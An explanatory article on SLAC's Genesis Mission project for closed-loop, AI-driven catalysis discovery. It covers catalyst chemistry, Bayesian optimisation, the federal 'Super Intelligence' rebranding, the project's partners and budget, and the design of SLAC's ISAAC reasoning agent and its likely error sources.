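# The SLAC-led Genesis Mission project on autonomous catalysis discovery

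## Catalysts, closed-loop experiments and what DOE means by "Super Intelligence"

The SLAC-led Genesis Mission project on autonomous catalysis discovery will connect artificial intelligence (AI) to experiments on catalysts, the substances that speed up chemical reactions. SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California leads the project. The US Department of Energy (DOE) selected it under the Genesis Mission, a national programme begun in November 2025 to use AI in science. SLAC (2026) announced the project on 8 October 2026 and described its aim as connecting "SI reasoning directly with experiments". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the name federal agencies have had to use for AI since the end of September. The project has published no results so far.

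### What a catalyst does

A catalyst speeds up a reaction without being consumed. Molecules react only if they have enough energy to cross a barrier, called the activation energy, and a catalyst provides a different route with a lower barrier. Most large chemical plants use solid catalysts. The reacting molecules stick to the catalyst's surface, rearrange there in several small steps and leave as products, which frees the surface for more molecules. Chemists call this sequence of steps the mechanism.

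A small change in the barrier has a large effect on the rate of a step, because the rate is roughly proportional to exp(−E/RT), where E is the barrier, R the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. At 500 kelvin (about 227 °C), a catalyst that lowers the barrier by 20 kilojoules per mole makes the step about 120 times as fast, other things being equal. A catalyst cannot change the balance between starting materials and products that a mixture would eventually reach. But where several reactions compete, it can favour one so strongly that a plant can draw off that reaction's product before the others have progressed much.

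Industry depends on catalysis because few large-scale reactions would be profitable without it. Ammonia plants use iron to make the raw material for fertiliser, refineries use porous minerals to break up heavy oil, and cars use platinum, palladium and rhodium to clean their exhaust. *Autonomous catalysis research with human–AI–robot collaboration* (Orouji, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes catalysis as essential to modern chemical manufacturing, and the search for new catalysts as slow, expensive and constrained by trial and error. The search is difficult partly because there are so many possible recipes. A chemist has to choose a metal, the size of its particles, the material that carries them, one or more additives and the conditions of preparation. Six such choices with ten options each give a million recipes.

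### Activity, selectivity and stability

Antifreeze and polyester both start from ethylene oxide, which is a good example of what a catalyst has to do well. To make it, plants pass ethylene and oxygen over small particles of silver. Two reactions then compete for the ethylene:

- the wanted one, 2 C₂H₄ + O₂ → 2 C₂H₄O, which gives ethylene oxide;
- plain burning, C₂H₄ + 3 O₂ → 2 CO₂ + 2 H₂O, which wastes the ethylene.

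Activity is how fast the catalyst makes the reaction go. Chemists state it per active site, per gram of catalyst or per unit of surface area, and two figures are comparable only if they use the same basis.

Selectivity is the share of the converted material that becomes the wanted product. If 100 molecules of ethylene react and 85 of them become ethylene oxide, the selectivity is 85%. Ethylene that passes through unchanged does not count, so a catalyst can be very selective but almost inactive. In a plant that converts 300,000 tonnes of ethylene a year, raising selectivity by one percentage point turns another 3,000 tonnes of that ethylene into the wanted product.

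Stability is how long the catalyst keeps its activity and selectivity in use. Operators of ethylene oxide plants expect a charge of catalyst to last for years.

Improving one of these qualities tends to worsen another. Heating the reactor speeds up both reactions, but it speeds up the burning more, so activity rises and selectivity falls. Heat also makes the silver particles merge into larger ones with less total surface area, so the catalyst slowly loses activity. Operators then raise the temperature to keep up output, which lowers selectivity further and ages the silver faster. Traces of a chlorine compound in the feed suppress the burning more than the wanted reaction, so selectivity improves but the overall rate drops. Too much chlorine poisons the catalyst.

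The best catalyst is therefore a compromise that depends on the price of ethylene and the plant. In Stanford University's *How SLAC is powering America’s AI science transformation*, Dimosthenis Sokaras, a senior scientist at SLAC, names nearly the same qualities as the grand challenges of catalysis: "selectivity, efficiency and durability". Durability is difficult to assess in a fast search because a proper test of stability may take months, whereas a laboratory can often measure activity and selectivity within hours.

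### Closed-loop experiments

In a closed-loop experiment, software uses each result to choose the next test. Applied to the silver catalyst, one turn of the loop would go as follows:

1. Propose. The software picks a recipe, for example silver with a certain amount of caesium as an additive.
2. Make. A chemist or a robot prepares the catalyst.
3. Test. The catalyst goes into a small reactor, and instruments record what comes out.
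4. Analyse. Software turns the raw signals into numbers such as activity and selectivity.
5. Choose again. The software adds the new numbers to everything it already has and picks the next recipe.

An ordinary screening campaign lacks the last step. The chemist lists all the samples in advance and tests them in turn, even if the first twenty results suggest that half of the list will not work. The loop does not require robots, since a person can carry samples from one machine to the next. A facility where robots make and test the samples with little human intervention is a self-driving laboratory. Closed loops are also central to what the government wants from the Genesis Mission. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the order that launched the programme directs DOE to create a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform".

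Orouji and colleagues favour self-driving laboratories but argue that people must keep overseeing them, to curate the data, check machine-generated hypotheses and set benchmarks that catch errors. The structure of the loop supports their argument. When the list of samples is fixed, a badly calibrated detector spoils the readings but does not affect the choice of what to test. In a closed loop, the next recipe also depends on those readings, so a small error in step 4 can send a whole campaign into the wrong region.

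### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a common way to make the choice in step 5. A statistical model, fitted to the results so far, predicts how well each untested recipe will do and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which is larger for recipes unlike those already tested. A selection rule then combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a score that balances testing recipes expected to do well against testing those the model is unsure about. The recipe with the highest score goes into the reactor.

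Suppose the best silver catalyst so far has a selectivity of 80%, and three candidates remain. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Predicted selectivity | Uncertainty (one standard deviation) | Prediction plus uncertainty | Expected improvement on 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 1 point | 83 | 2.0 points |
| B | 78% | 6 points | 84 | 1.5 points |
| C | 70% | 4 points | 74 | about 0.01 points |

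A chemist who looked only at the predictions would test A. A simple optimistic rule adds the uncertainty to the prediction, which puts B first. B's predicted value is lower than A's, but it is so uncertain that B could turn out much better. If the errors follow a bell curve, B has about a one in four chance of beating 82%. Another popular rule uses the expected improvement, which is the average gain over the present best, counting every outcome below 80% as zero gain. A scores slightly higher by that rule. The results differ because the two rules treat uncertainty differently, and a person decides which rule to use and how much weight to give uncertainty.

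Suppose the laboratory follows the optimistic rule, tests B and measures 74%. B is a disappointing catalyst, but the test is still useful. If C has a similar composition to B, the refitted model might predict 67% for C, give or take 3 points, while the prediction for A hardly changes. The scores become 83 for A and 70 for C, so the laboratory tests A next. After these two tests, it has good reason not to test C.

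An algorithm can save many tests when there are a million possible recipes and only a few hundred can be tested, provided that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. If the model underestimates its uncertainty, the algorithm will keep choosing small variations on recipes already tested. The method also optimises only what the user includes in the score. Users tend to leave out qualities that take months to measure, or to use quicker substitutes.

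A more basic limit for SLAC is that Bayesian optimisation can find a good recipe without explaining why it works. SLAC says its project aims to speed up the scientific understanding of catalytic processes, so people or software must also work out the mechanism. AI "reasoning" and X-ray measurements are meant to help with this.

### SLAC and its X-ray sources

Stanford University operates SLAC, a DOE national laboratory in Menlo Park, California. The laboratory began in the 1960s as a centre for particle physics, built around a linear accelerator about three kilometres long. Much of its work today uses accelerated electrons to make X-rays, and it has two large facilities for this.

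The Stanford Synchrotron Radiation Lightsource (SSRL) is a synchrotron, a ring in which electrons circulate at almost the speed of light. The electrons give off intense X-rays wherever magnets bend their path, and these X-rays travel to experimental stations called beamlines. Researchers there can tune the X-rays to one element in a sample. They can work out the chemical state of that element's atoms and the distances to neighbouring atoms from how the sample absorbs the X-rays. X-rays with enough energy pass through a suitable reactor window and the gas inside, so researchers can measure a catalyst this way while it is working, which chemists call an operando measurement. This matters because many catalysts change their structure under reaction conditions, and a sample that has cooled in air may no longer have the surface that catalysed the reaction.

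The Linac Coherent Light Source (LCLS) is an X-ray laser. It sends electrons from the linear accelerator through long rows of alternating magnets, which make them emit X-rays in extremely bright pulses. The pulses last for femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), short enough to capture atoms while bonds are breaking and forming. Roughly speaking, LCLS is suited to studying the individual steps of a reaction, and SSRL to following a catalyst as it changes over minutes or hours.

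SLAC has practical reasons to want automation at both facilities. LCLS can deliver up to a million pulses per second, which Stanford University says produces up to 40 terabytes of data per second. Chris Tassone, who directs SLAC's energy sciences, points out that people cannot process data that fast in real time. SSRL and LCLS are also user facilities, where outside scientists apply for a limited number of hours, so an uninformative measurement takes up time that another group could have used.

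### "Super Intelligence"

SLAC's announcement used the phrase "Super Intelligence (SI)-driven autonomous discovery". The term "Super Intelligence" reflects a change of vocabulary that can be dated almost to the day. It is not a claim about a new and more powerful kind of system, though readers who know "superintelligence" from debates about the future of AI could easily take it for one.

DOE used the term "artificial intelligence (AI)" when it launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, in *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). It still used "AI" when it named the first projects on 22 July 2026. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) has "AI-driven" discovery in its full title and "AI-enabled scientific workflows" in its text, and does not mention Super Intelligence.

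The term "Super Intelligence" came from President Trump. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces it to a July 2025 speech in which Trump complained that he did not like "anything that's artificial". He tried out "supreme intelligence" in December 2025, opened an online poll on several alternatives on 19 September 2026, and settled on "Super Intelligence" three days later at the United Nations. On 29 September he signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires the executive branch to replace "AI" with "SI" as far as the law permits. The stated reason, which Hendrix quotes, is that the new term better captures "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities of these technologies".

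DOE's next round of awards came nine days after the order. In the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), Under Secretary Darío Gil spoke of "the promise of Super Intelligence for science". Eleven weeks earlier, in July, he had discussed the same programme by looking forward to what happens "when AI and science advance together".

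The replacement was incomplete. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that half of the 12 larger projects DOE listed in October had "AI" in their titles. One is a "Multi-agent AI Expert" for geothermal reservoirs, which DOE describes as an SI platform. The web address of SLAC's announcement still contains "ai-driven", and the text mentions the laboratory's expertise in "machine learning and artificial intelligence". Berkeley Lab, another DOE laboratory, explains on its Genesis Mission page that super intelligence is "commonly referred to as artificial intelligence (AI)", then uses "AI" for most of the page.

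The two terms also currently have the same meaning in law. The order defines Super Intelligence using the existing federal definition of AI, a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, a lawyer's analysis from the day after the order, concludes that the immediate change is in wording and that agencies need not rewrite older documents. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a statutory definition of the new term.

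Superintelligence, usually written as one word, has an older and very different meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls it "an existing term of art", and Giella says it usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. One technology executive Giella interviewed set the bar at surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field. Some politicians want to reserve the word for this older meaning. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has said that Congress will not use "SI" unless it means a frontier language model at or near that level.

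The label on SLAC's project therefore shows when the announcement appeared and that a federal laboratory wrote it. It doesn't show which models the project will use, how autonomously they will operate, or whether they are better than a good chemist at any part of the work. The order's definition of Super Intelligence covers both a program that only does the three-candidate calculation above and a machine that could reason better than any living chemist.

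DOE's description of the shared Genesis Mission platform is more informative. In July the department promised the first project teams AI agent frameworks (software that lets a language model plan steps and operate tools), advanced models and software from industry partners, and time on the national laboratories' supercomputers.

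## The catalysis project SLAC will lead

The project's formal title is "Closed-Loop Autonomous Discovery of Mechanistic Activity-Selectivity-Stability Rules in Catalysis", and its principal investigator is Dimosthenis Sokaras of SLAC. Brookhaven Lab (2026) lists it among the Genesis Mission's Phase I projects, which receive short feasibility awards. Phase II awards are larger and last three years.

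### Money and partners

DOE announced six Phase I and 12 Phase II awards on 8 October. The $159 million in its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) covers only the Phase II awards, so none of it goes to Sokaras's Phase I project. DOE's *DE FOA 0003612*, the call for applications, offered Phase I teams $500,000 to $750,000 for about nine months in its March 2026 version. The partner laboratories give no figure for this award.

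Two other national laboratories, Brookhaven Lab and Berkeley Lab, are partners. Brookhaven lists the project among 30 it contributes to, and Berkeley lists it among 39. All of these projects are "pending final funding agreements" between DOE and the lead organisations. Neither lab describes its share of the work, but both operate synchrotrons, as SLAC does, so they could plausibly contribute X-ray measurements.

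The team probably has at least one member besides SLAC, Brookhaven and Berkeley Lab, which are all national laboratories. DOE's call requires every Phase I team to draw on at least two of three groups: national laboratories, companies, and universities or non-profits. Any such partner need not receive money, but it must provide "significant intellectual leadership".

If four institutions shared the award equally, each would get between $125,000 and about $190,000. That would pay a few researchers part-time but would hardly cover a new robotic laboratory, so the team will depend on equipment its members already have. The budget need not cover beam time, because DOE's X-ray facilities do not charge scientists who publish their results.

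### Caltech and the Liquid Sunlight Alliance

The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) may be the missing partner. It announced its own catalyst project on the same day as SLAC, in *DOE Funds AI-Driven Catalyst Discovery Project as Part of Genesis Mission* (2026). The project aims to better understand how certain catalysts work, and it builds on research by the Liquid Sunlight Alliance (LiSA). DOE set up LiSA in 2020, with Caltech in the lead, to develop ways of making liquid fuels from sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and nitrogen.

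This is probably the SLAC-led project. The date and subject match, and SLAC and Berkeley Lab both joined LiSA at the start. The illustration in Caltech's announcement shows a workflow from an X-ray beamline through AI to improved catalysts, which fits a project with three synchrotron laboratories on the team. Having a university on the team would also satisfy DOE's rule about mixed teams. However, Caltech's project summary mentions neither SLAC nor Sokaras, so the link is an inference.

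If it is correct, Caltech's most likely contribution is LiSA's knowledge of catalysts for making fuels, and perhaps its equipment. LiSA already has a device that could supply data to a closed loop, an automated gas diffusion electrode (autoGDE) built by Joel Haber's High-Throughput Experimentation group at Caltech. A gas diffusion electrode is porous and brings a gas such as carbon dioxide directly to the catalyst, so the reaction can run much faster than with gas dissolved in water.

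The autoGDE is, however, part of the plans for a different Genesis Mission award. In July, Caltech described a project in which the chemist Theodor Agapie and colleagues will first automate the device further, then use AI to explore electrochemical ways of making and breaking chemical bonds. This is apparently the Caltech-led "AI-Enabled Electrochemical Refinery", which Berkeley Lab lists under advanced manufacturing. Berkeley Lab lists the SLAC-led project under autonomous laboratories.

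### Why DOE filed it under autonomous laboratories

The 11th challenge in DOE's Genesis Mission call, "Achieving AI-Driven Autonomous Laboratories", has five focus areas for 2026. Sokaras's project almost certainly belongs to "Correlation to Understanding", because it is the only one that comes from Basic Energy Sciences, the DOE office that supports fundamental research on catalysis. The other four concern laboratory robots, computer networks, the maintenance of fusion plants and brain-like circuits for robots.

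In that focus area, DOE wants AI that does more than automate data collection and optimisation. It should find a pattern in experimental data that current scientific models do not predict, then generate "a plausible new explanation as a testable hypothesis". The next experiments would test that hypothesis.

Teams that mainly wanted a better catalyst could apply under a separate challenge, the 12th, on designing materials. DOE invited proposals there for platinum-free versions of the oxygen reduction catalysts that devices such as fuel cells need, and the catalysts also had to avoid the other platinum-group metals. Teams were to predict how well materials would perform and use AI to guide their synthesis.

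### What the title commits the team to

"Closed-loop" means that the results of earlier experiments guide the choice of later ones, rather than an AI model interpreting the data only after a fixed list of samples has been measured. Read together with the focus area, "autonomous discovery" means that software should notice something unexpected and propose a reason for it. The title doesn't specify who approves the hypotheses, or whether robots or people prepare the samples. In its description of the challenge, DOE asks for automation of "at least some parts" of the experimental work.

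The hardest requirements are in the words "mechanistic" and "rules". For example, a search among silver catalysts for ethylene oxide might find a better catalyst, a recipe containing caesium that raises selectivity from 80% to 87%. If the chemist also finds in the data that selectivity rises with caesium content up to a certain amount and then falls, that is a rule, but it applies only to caesium. A mechanistic rule would explain the improvement by what happens to the individual reaction steps on the catalyst's surface.

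A simplified version can be written down. Let E_w be the barrier for the wanted reaction and E_b the barrier for burning. Other things being equal, the ratio of the two rates is proportional to

exp((E_b − E_w)/RT).

At 80% selectivity, four molecules of ethylene take the wanted route for every one that burns. RT is about 4.2 kilojoules per mole at 500 kelvin. If caesium widens the gap between the barriers by 2 kilojoules per mole, the ratio grows by a factor of about 1.6, from 4 to about 6.5, and selectivity reaches 87%. By the same rule, an untried additive that widens the gap by the same amount should give the same gain, and one that doesn't change the gap should give none. Experiments could confirm or refute either prediction.

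Barriers are hard to measure directly, so chemists usually state such rules in terms of a descriptor, a measurable or computable quantity that predicts how a catalyst will perform. A common one is the adsorption energy, which describes how strongly a molecule sticks to the surface:

E_ads = E(surface with molecule) − E(bare surface) − E(free molecule).

A more negative value means stronger binding. An important intermediate that binds too weakly leaves before it can react, while one that binds too strongly stays and blocks the surface. The most active catalysts therefore tend to bind such intermediates moderately.

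Researchers usually calculate adsorption energies with density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate quantum method for calculating the energies of molecules and solids. Its errors for binding to metal surfaces are often 10 to 20 kilojoules per mole, several times the 2 kilojoules that changed the outcome in the silver example. The errors partly cancel when researchers compare similar surfaces, but calculation alone will often not settle questions about selectivity, which is a good reason to connect the reasoning software to experiments.

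Rules can also come directly from data. *Learning design rules for selective oxidation catalysts* (2021) used an algorithm called subgroup discovery, which looks for limits on physical and chemical quantities that distinguish the best catalysts. The rules have the form "if x is above this value and y is below that one, expect a good catalyst". They are useful for choosing what to make next and can suggest a mechanism, but they do not prove it, since x may correlate with good performance only because both depend on something nobody measured.

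A search for catalysts can succeed without producing a rule. Northwestern University's Trienens Institute describes a campaign of 379 experiments that yielded seven ruthenium-based oxides, each more active and more durable than the previous leading materials. An industrial chemist might prefer those oxides to any rule. Sokaras's team could also find better catalysts without establishing a rule, which is the goal in its project's title. Even if it does establish one, it may not find a catalyst that beats the best on the market.

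"Activity-Selectivity-Stability" adds another difficulty, because the three qualities depend on different processes. Activity and selectivity depend on the barriers of the reaction steps, while stability often depends on something else, such as metal particles merging or atoms dissolving into a liquid. If one descriptor governs all three, a single rule would be enough. More probably, the team would need several rules, including some for how much of one quality a catalyst loses when another improves. The title is consistent with either. In both cases the team has to measure all three qualities for every catalyst, and stability takes by far the longest to measure.

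### The reaction, the instruments and the targets

SLAC summarizes the award's subject as "catalytic processes important for energy and chemical production", which could mean almost any large industrial reaction. Brookhaven Lab and Berkeley Lab name no reaction, instrument or numerical target in their lists, and the only investigator they name is Sokaras.

The best guess is that the project will study a reaction that uses electricity to turn carbon dioxide into fuels or chemicals. LiSA works on such reactions, and *ISAAC*, the website for SLAC's existing AI system for reasoning about catalysts, uses the conversion of carbon dioxide to ethylene as its example. The site mentions no link between ISAAC and the new award.

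SLAC (2026) gave more detail about the Phase I project it won in July, which is on recovering metals from battery waste. It named the lead researcher and three coinvestigators, and said the team would compare its AI approach with conventional literature searches and recovery methods. An equivalent test for the catalysis project would give the software and an experienced chemist the same reaction and the same number of experiments, then compare their findings.

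Phase I requires some comparison of this kind. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026), a team must design and demonstrate a "clear, tangible research workflow" that uses AI, with a concrete evaluation. Berkeley Lab (2026) says the evaluation is meant to find out whether the approach speeds up discovery, improves predictions or experiments, or generates new insight. A team can therefore meet DOE's requirements without finding a new catalyst, and arguably even with a negative answer, if the evaluation is good.

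### How many cycles fit into nine months

Nine months is about 39 weeks. If the team spends nine weeks connecting software to instruments and the last four on analysis, it has 26 weeks for experiments. The number of catalysts it can make and measure then depends mainly on how long each cycle takes and whether each one needs X-rays. The table shows three cases, and all the inputs are assumptions chosen to be plausible for a small project that uses existing equipment.

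| Way of working | Measurements | Different catalysts | Rules tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays in every cycle: 15 days of beam time, three measurements a day | 45 | 30 | 3 |
| Ordinary laboratory tests, one at a time: two working days per cycle | 65 | about 43 | 4 |
| Robots test eight catalysts at once: two days per round, seven days a week, equipment working 70% of the time | about 510 | about 340 | 34 |

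The third column is smaller than the second because a third of the measurements go to repeats and reference samples. A careful team would not want to cut these. In August, UC Santa Barbara's *Round-Robin Catalysis* (2026) described a SLAC-led study in which four laboratories tested the same catalyst for turning carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. The researchers wanted to show how much AI models depend on highly reproducible data. If a catalyst gives different results in different reactors, software may mistakenly attribute the difference to chemistry.

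The last column assumes ten catalysts per rule. A minimal test could use five values of the descriptor, with two catalysts of different composition at each value. If the rule is right, performance should change with the descriptor as predicted, and the two catalysts at each value should perform alike. Ten catalysts are enough to expose a bad rule, but establishing that a rule holds would take more, especially if the effect is small.

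Discovering a rule from scratch takes more data. *Learning design rules for selective oxidation catalysts* derived its rules from 120 catalysts containing ruthenium, tungsten and phosphorus, all made and tested in the oxidation of propylene. A team that tested one catalyst at a time would reach about a third of that number in 26 weeks. With robots, it could fill nearly three data sets of that size in the same time. But the software would choose eight catalysts at once and see their results together, so it would make only about 64 decisions over 510 measurements and would not get eight times as many chances to learn.

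The figure of 34 is also far too high for rules about mechanism. Activity and selectivity data show that a catalyst is better, but the team will usually need operando X-ray measurements or similar evidence to find out why. The team could sensibly screen widely in the laboratory and take the 30 most informative catalysts to the beamline, but this would still limit it to about three mechanistic rules. If Brookhaven and Berkeley Lab each supplied as much beam time as SLAC, the limit would rise to about nine.

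Testing for stability lowers the number again. Fifteen days of beam time is 360 hours. If the team followed three catalysts through a 100-hour ageing test under X-rays, one after another, it would have 60 hours left, enough for about seven ordinary measurements. It could instead age the catalysts in the laboratory and measure each one at the beamline before and after. With 45 measurements and the same share of repeats, that allows 15 catalysts, enough to test one rule properly. The laboratory ageing is manageable, since one reactor running continuously could complete 43 such tests in 26 weeks. But 100 hours is short for an industrial catalyst that has to last for years.

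If LiSA or another programme has already measured a few hundred suitable catalysts, software could look for rules in those results, and the team could use all its own cycles to test the rules. That is probably the only realistic way for a project of this size to achieve everything described in its title. One to three well-tested rules about a single reaction would be a good result.

The team may have less than nine months. DOE told applicants to plan for 1 July 2026 to 31 March 2027, but it announced this award on 8 October. If the end date still applies, the team has about 25 weeks, which leaves 12 for experiments after the same allowance for preparation and analysis. The number of laboratory tests would fall by more than half. The Department of Energy (2026) also gave Phase I teams a deadline of 17 December 2026 to apply for Phase II, ten weeks after the October announcement. DOE set that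 date before it chose these six projects and may allow them more time. If it does not, Sokaras's team will have to apply for the larger award with little more than a plan and some first measurements.

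## ISAAC: SLAC's existing AI system for reasoning about catalysts

Sokaras's team may not have to write its reasoning software from scratch. He already leads ISAAC (Integrated Scientific Agentic AI for Catalysis), an AI system that collects evidence about catalysts and weighs competing explanations of how they work. Six national laboratories take part: Argonne, Berkeley Lab, Brookhaven, Lawrence Livermore, Oak Ridge and SLAC, which hosts the system's website. DOE's Office of Basic Energy Sciences funds ISAAC through the AI Pathfinder initiative.

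ISAAC predates the October award. The DOE Office of Science's *HR1 FY2025 AI investments*, apparently named after H.R. 1, the budget law Congress passed in July 2025, lists Sokaras as ISAAC's principal investigator. ISAAC was also one of 16 "early seedling" teams whose needs shaped the Genesis Mission's shared computing platform, according to DOE's *ModCon* (May 2026), a presentation by the consortium that develops AI tools for the mission. SLAC has described ISAAC's design in some detail but has published no test results.

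### From stored measurements to a confidence score

The first task is to combine measurements from different places in one collection. Catalysis researchers have no structured repository for experimental data and rarely publish machine-readable data sets, according to *Towards a new era for open and FAIR data in catalysis research* (2025). ISAAC therefore uses a common schema, a fixed format for describing measurements and calculations from any source. Four of the laboratories (Argonne, Berkeley Lab, Brookhaven and SLAC) operate synchrotrons, while Oak Ridge has neutron sources, which are good at locating hydrogen and therefore useful for studying the liquid next to a catalyst.

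raven-ai's *DataModels*, the public design notes of a separate software project, reproduces ISAAC's database tables. Each record has a 26-character identifier, a type, a scientific domain, a creation time and a flexible block of data. Other tables hold templates and a shared vocabulary. People can propose new terms, and the database stores the proposer's name, the reviewer's decision and any comment.

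A shared vocabulary matters because the same number can mean different things in two laboratories. In ISAAC's example reaction, the electrical conversion of carbon dioxide to ethylene, chemists report the voltage on more than one scale. At 25 °C, the voltage on the reversible hydrogen scale equals that on the standard hydrogen scale plus 0.059 times the pH. In a neutral liquid (pH 7), −1.0 volt on the standard scale is about −0.6 volt on the reversible one. Software that compared two records without accounting for their scales could show a difference between catalysts that came only from the scales.

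The second part of ISAAC is an AI agent that plans a line of inquiry and calls on three kinds of tools. Spectral analysis uses a raw X-ray spectrum to infer properties of the sample, such as the chemical state of its metal atoms. A search of the digitised literature finds earlier results. First-principles calculations, which include DFT, estimate quantities such as adsorption energies. DFT software can take about 48 hours to calculate how one molecule settles on a model surface, and researchers usually have to try many starting positions.

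The agent then proposes competing explanations. According to SLAC, each must come with "the observations that would refute it". The agent reaches verdicts on whether a particular measurement, calculation or publication supports an explanation. Every verdict cites its source and raises or lowers the explanation's confidence score.

When there is too little evidence, ISAAC can request a new measurement and add the result to the existing evidence. SLAC's diagram of this process lists "agent-run experiment" as a fourth source of evidence, alongside measurements, calculations and literature. The designers evidently expect software to run some experiments itself, which would require automated control of the instruments.

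### What the scientist decides

The agent plans the inquiry, chooses tools and proposes explanations. A scientist can add a hypothesis, challenge a verdict or redirect the inquiry, and makes the final judgement about which explanation holds. The scientist's ideas have to meet the same standard of evidence as the agent's.

Under this division, a senior chemist apparently cannot raise a score just by being sure of a favourite theory, because the score follows from the cited verdicts by "one fixed standard". But the chemist can still reject an explanation with a high score. That is sensible for a new system, provided that it records these rejections, because the standard will need changing if most of them turn out to be right.

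People must also choose the fixed standard before any inquiry begins. It must specify, for example, how much a spectrum counts compared with a calculation. SLAC has not published these weights or explained whether a person, a program or the language model sets the strength of each verdict.

### Weighing two explanations: an illustration

A confidence score could use Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability. The formula in the following example is not ISAAC's own, and the numbers are invented.

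Take the silver catalyst that becomes more selective when a chemist adds caesium. Two explanations are possible:

- Surface explanation: caesium changes the silver surface, which favours the wanted reaction over burning.
- Support explanation: caesium neutralises acidic spots on the material that carries the silver. Without caesium, some of the finished ethylene oxide would break down there and burn.

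Both explanations can be tested on pure silver powder, which has no support. If caesium has no effect on the powder, that is evidence against the surface explanation, while a full effect is evidence against the support explanation.

Assume that exactly one explanation is right and that both are equally likely at the start, which means odds of 1 to 1. The strength of each piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio:

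likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the surface explanation is right) / P(evidence, if the support explanation is right).

The rule is to multiply the odds by each ratio in turn. Suppose an operando X-ray spectrum shows that caesium changes the chemical state of the silver. If this result has a probability of 80% under the surface explanation and 20% under the support explanation, the ratio is 4. A DFT calculation then shows that caesium widens the gap between the two reaction barriers. That result is three times as likely under the surface explanation, so its ratio is 3. The literature search then turns up an experiment in which caesium helped less on a support with few acidic spots. That result is twice as likely under the support explanation, so its ratio is 0.5.

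| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds for the surface explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| X-ray spectrum | 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| DFT calculation | 3 | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| Earlier experiment | 0.5 | 6 to 1 | 86% |

The same arithmetic can help choose the next measurement. Suppose caesium has a 90% chance of improving the pure silver powder if the surface explanation is right, and a 10% chance if the support explanation is right. An improvement would multiply the odds of the surface explanation by 9 and raise confidence in it from 86% to 98%, while no improvement would divide the odds by 9 and lower confidence to 40%. The powder test is worth doing because either result would change the chemist's opinion substantially.

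### Counting one spectrum twice

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Suppose the X-ray spectrum enters the system twice, once as a beamline record and once through a journal article that reports it. The software multiplies by 4 again, raising the odds from 6:1 to 24:1 and confidence from 86% to 96%, although the second copy adds no new information. A third copy, perhaps from a review article, would raise confidence to 99%.

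Two spectra of the same sample can share an error even when neither is a copy of the other. For example, the support explanation could be right, and the change in the silver could come from contamination, which affects 20% of samples. A second spectrum of a contaminated sample would then show the same change as the first. The change would also reappear if the surface explanation were right. The second spectrum therefore has a ratio close to 1 and should hardly move the score. A spectrum of a fresh sample from another laboratory could justify the full factor of 4, as long as that laboratory does not have the same source of contamination.

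ISAAC is particularly prone to this problem because it combines raw data, calculations and publications. For example, a theorist may have adjusted a calculation to match a spectrum already in the repository, and the two would then look like independent support for the same explanation. To avoid this, the database needs to record which results depend on which samples and earlier data.

### Known weaknesses of language-model agents

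Language models also introduce errors. *LABMATE*, a 2025 workshop paper by Acharya, Sharma and colleagues on using AI agents to speed up catalysis experiments, calls language models unreliable for making decisions because they can hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements that sound plausible. This is a known problem in literature searches. ISAAC's specialised tools should reduce such errors, since a program for spectral analysis does not invent peaks in the way a language model might. But the agent can still make mistakes when it chooses a tool or interprets the output.

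Even a modest error rate weakens the evidence. If the agent misreports one spectrum in ten, in either direction, the chance that it reports a change in the silver is 74% under the surface explanation (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 26% under the support explanation. This lowers the ratio from 4 to about 2.8 and the final confidence from 86% to 81%. If it misreports one in five, the ratio is about 2.1 and the confidence 76%. An accurate score therefore has to include the agent's error rate, which SLAC has not published for ISAAC.

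A second weakness is settling on one idea too early. *Agentic Inference of Adsorbate Configurations on Catalyst Surfaces from Vibrational Spectra* (2026) describes SIREN, a system of five agents that uses the vibrations of molecules' bonds to infer which molecules sit on a catalyst and how they are arranged. To keep the search from getting stuck around an early guess, one agent is instructed to propose a wide range of "materially different hypotheses", treating one, two and three carbon monoxide molecules as separate possibilities. Another agent makes small changes to the best candidate so far.

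Wide searches are important in catalysis because different mechanisms can produce the same measurements. *Prospects for Using Artificial Intelligence to Understand Intrinsic Kinetics* (2025) calls this the "many-to-one" challenge. In the silver example, suppose nobody has proposed a third explanation that was as likely as each of the other two at the start and fits all three pieces of evidence as well as the surface explanation does. Confidence in the surface explanation should then be 46%, not 86%. ISAAC always compares explanations with rivals, which helps, but the comparison can mislead if the list of rivals leaves out a plausible one. SLAC does not explain how the agent decides that the list is long enough.

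Hypotheses that an agent invents to fit a surprising result need special care. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes agents that choose experiments on lithium-ion conductors. One agent calls a language model twice, first to look for abnormal samples in the existing data, and then to propose a follow-up experiment and a hypothesis to explain the abnormality. Another agent looks for trends and has to justify each new sample it suggests. One version runs Bayesian optimisation before the language model reasons. The agents also track earlier hypotheses and evaluate whether they were valid.

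This is close to what DOE wants from the catalysis project. The follow-up experiment is essential because a hypothesis written to explain an abnormal sample will fit that sample, and the model could have generated many others that fit equally well. Even odds are therefore too high a starting point. If the surface explanation started at odds of 1 to 6, for example, the three pieces of evidence in the table would only raise its probability to 50%.

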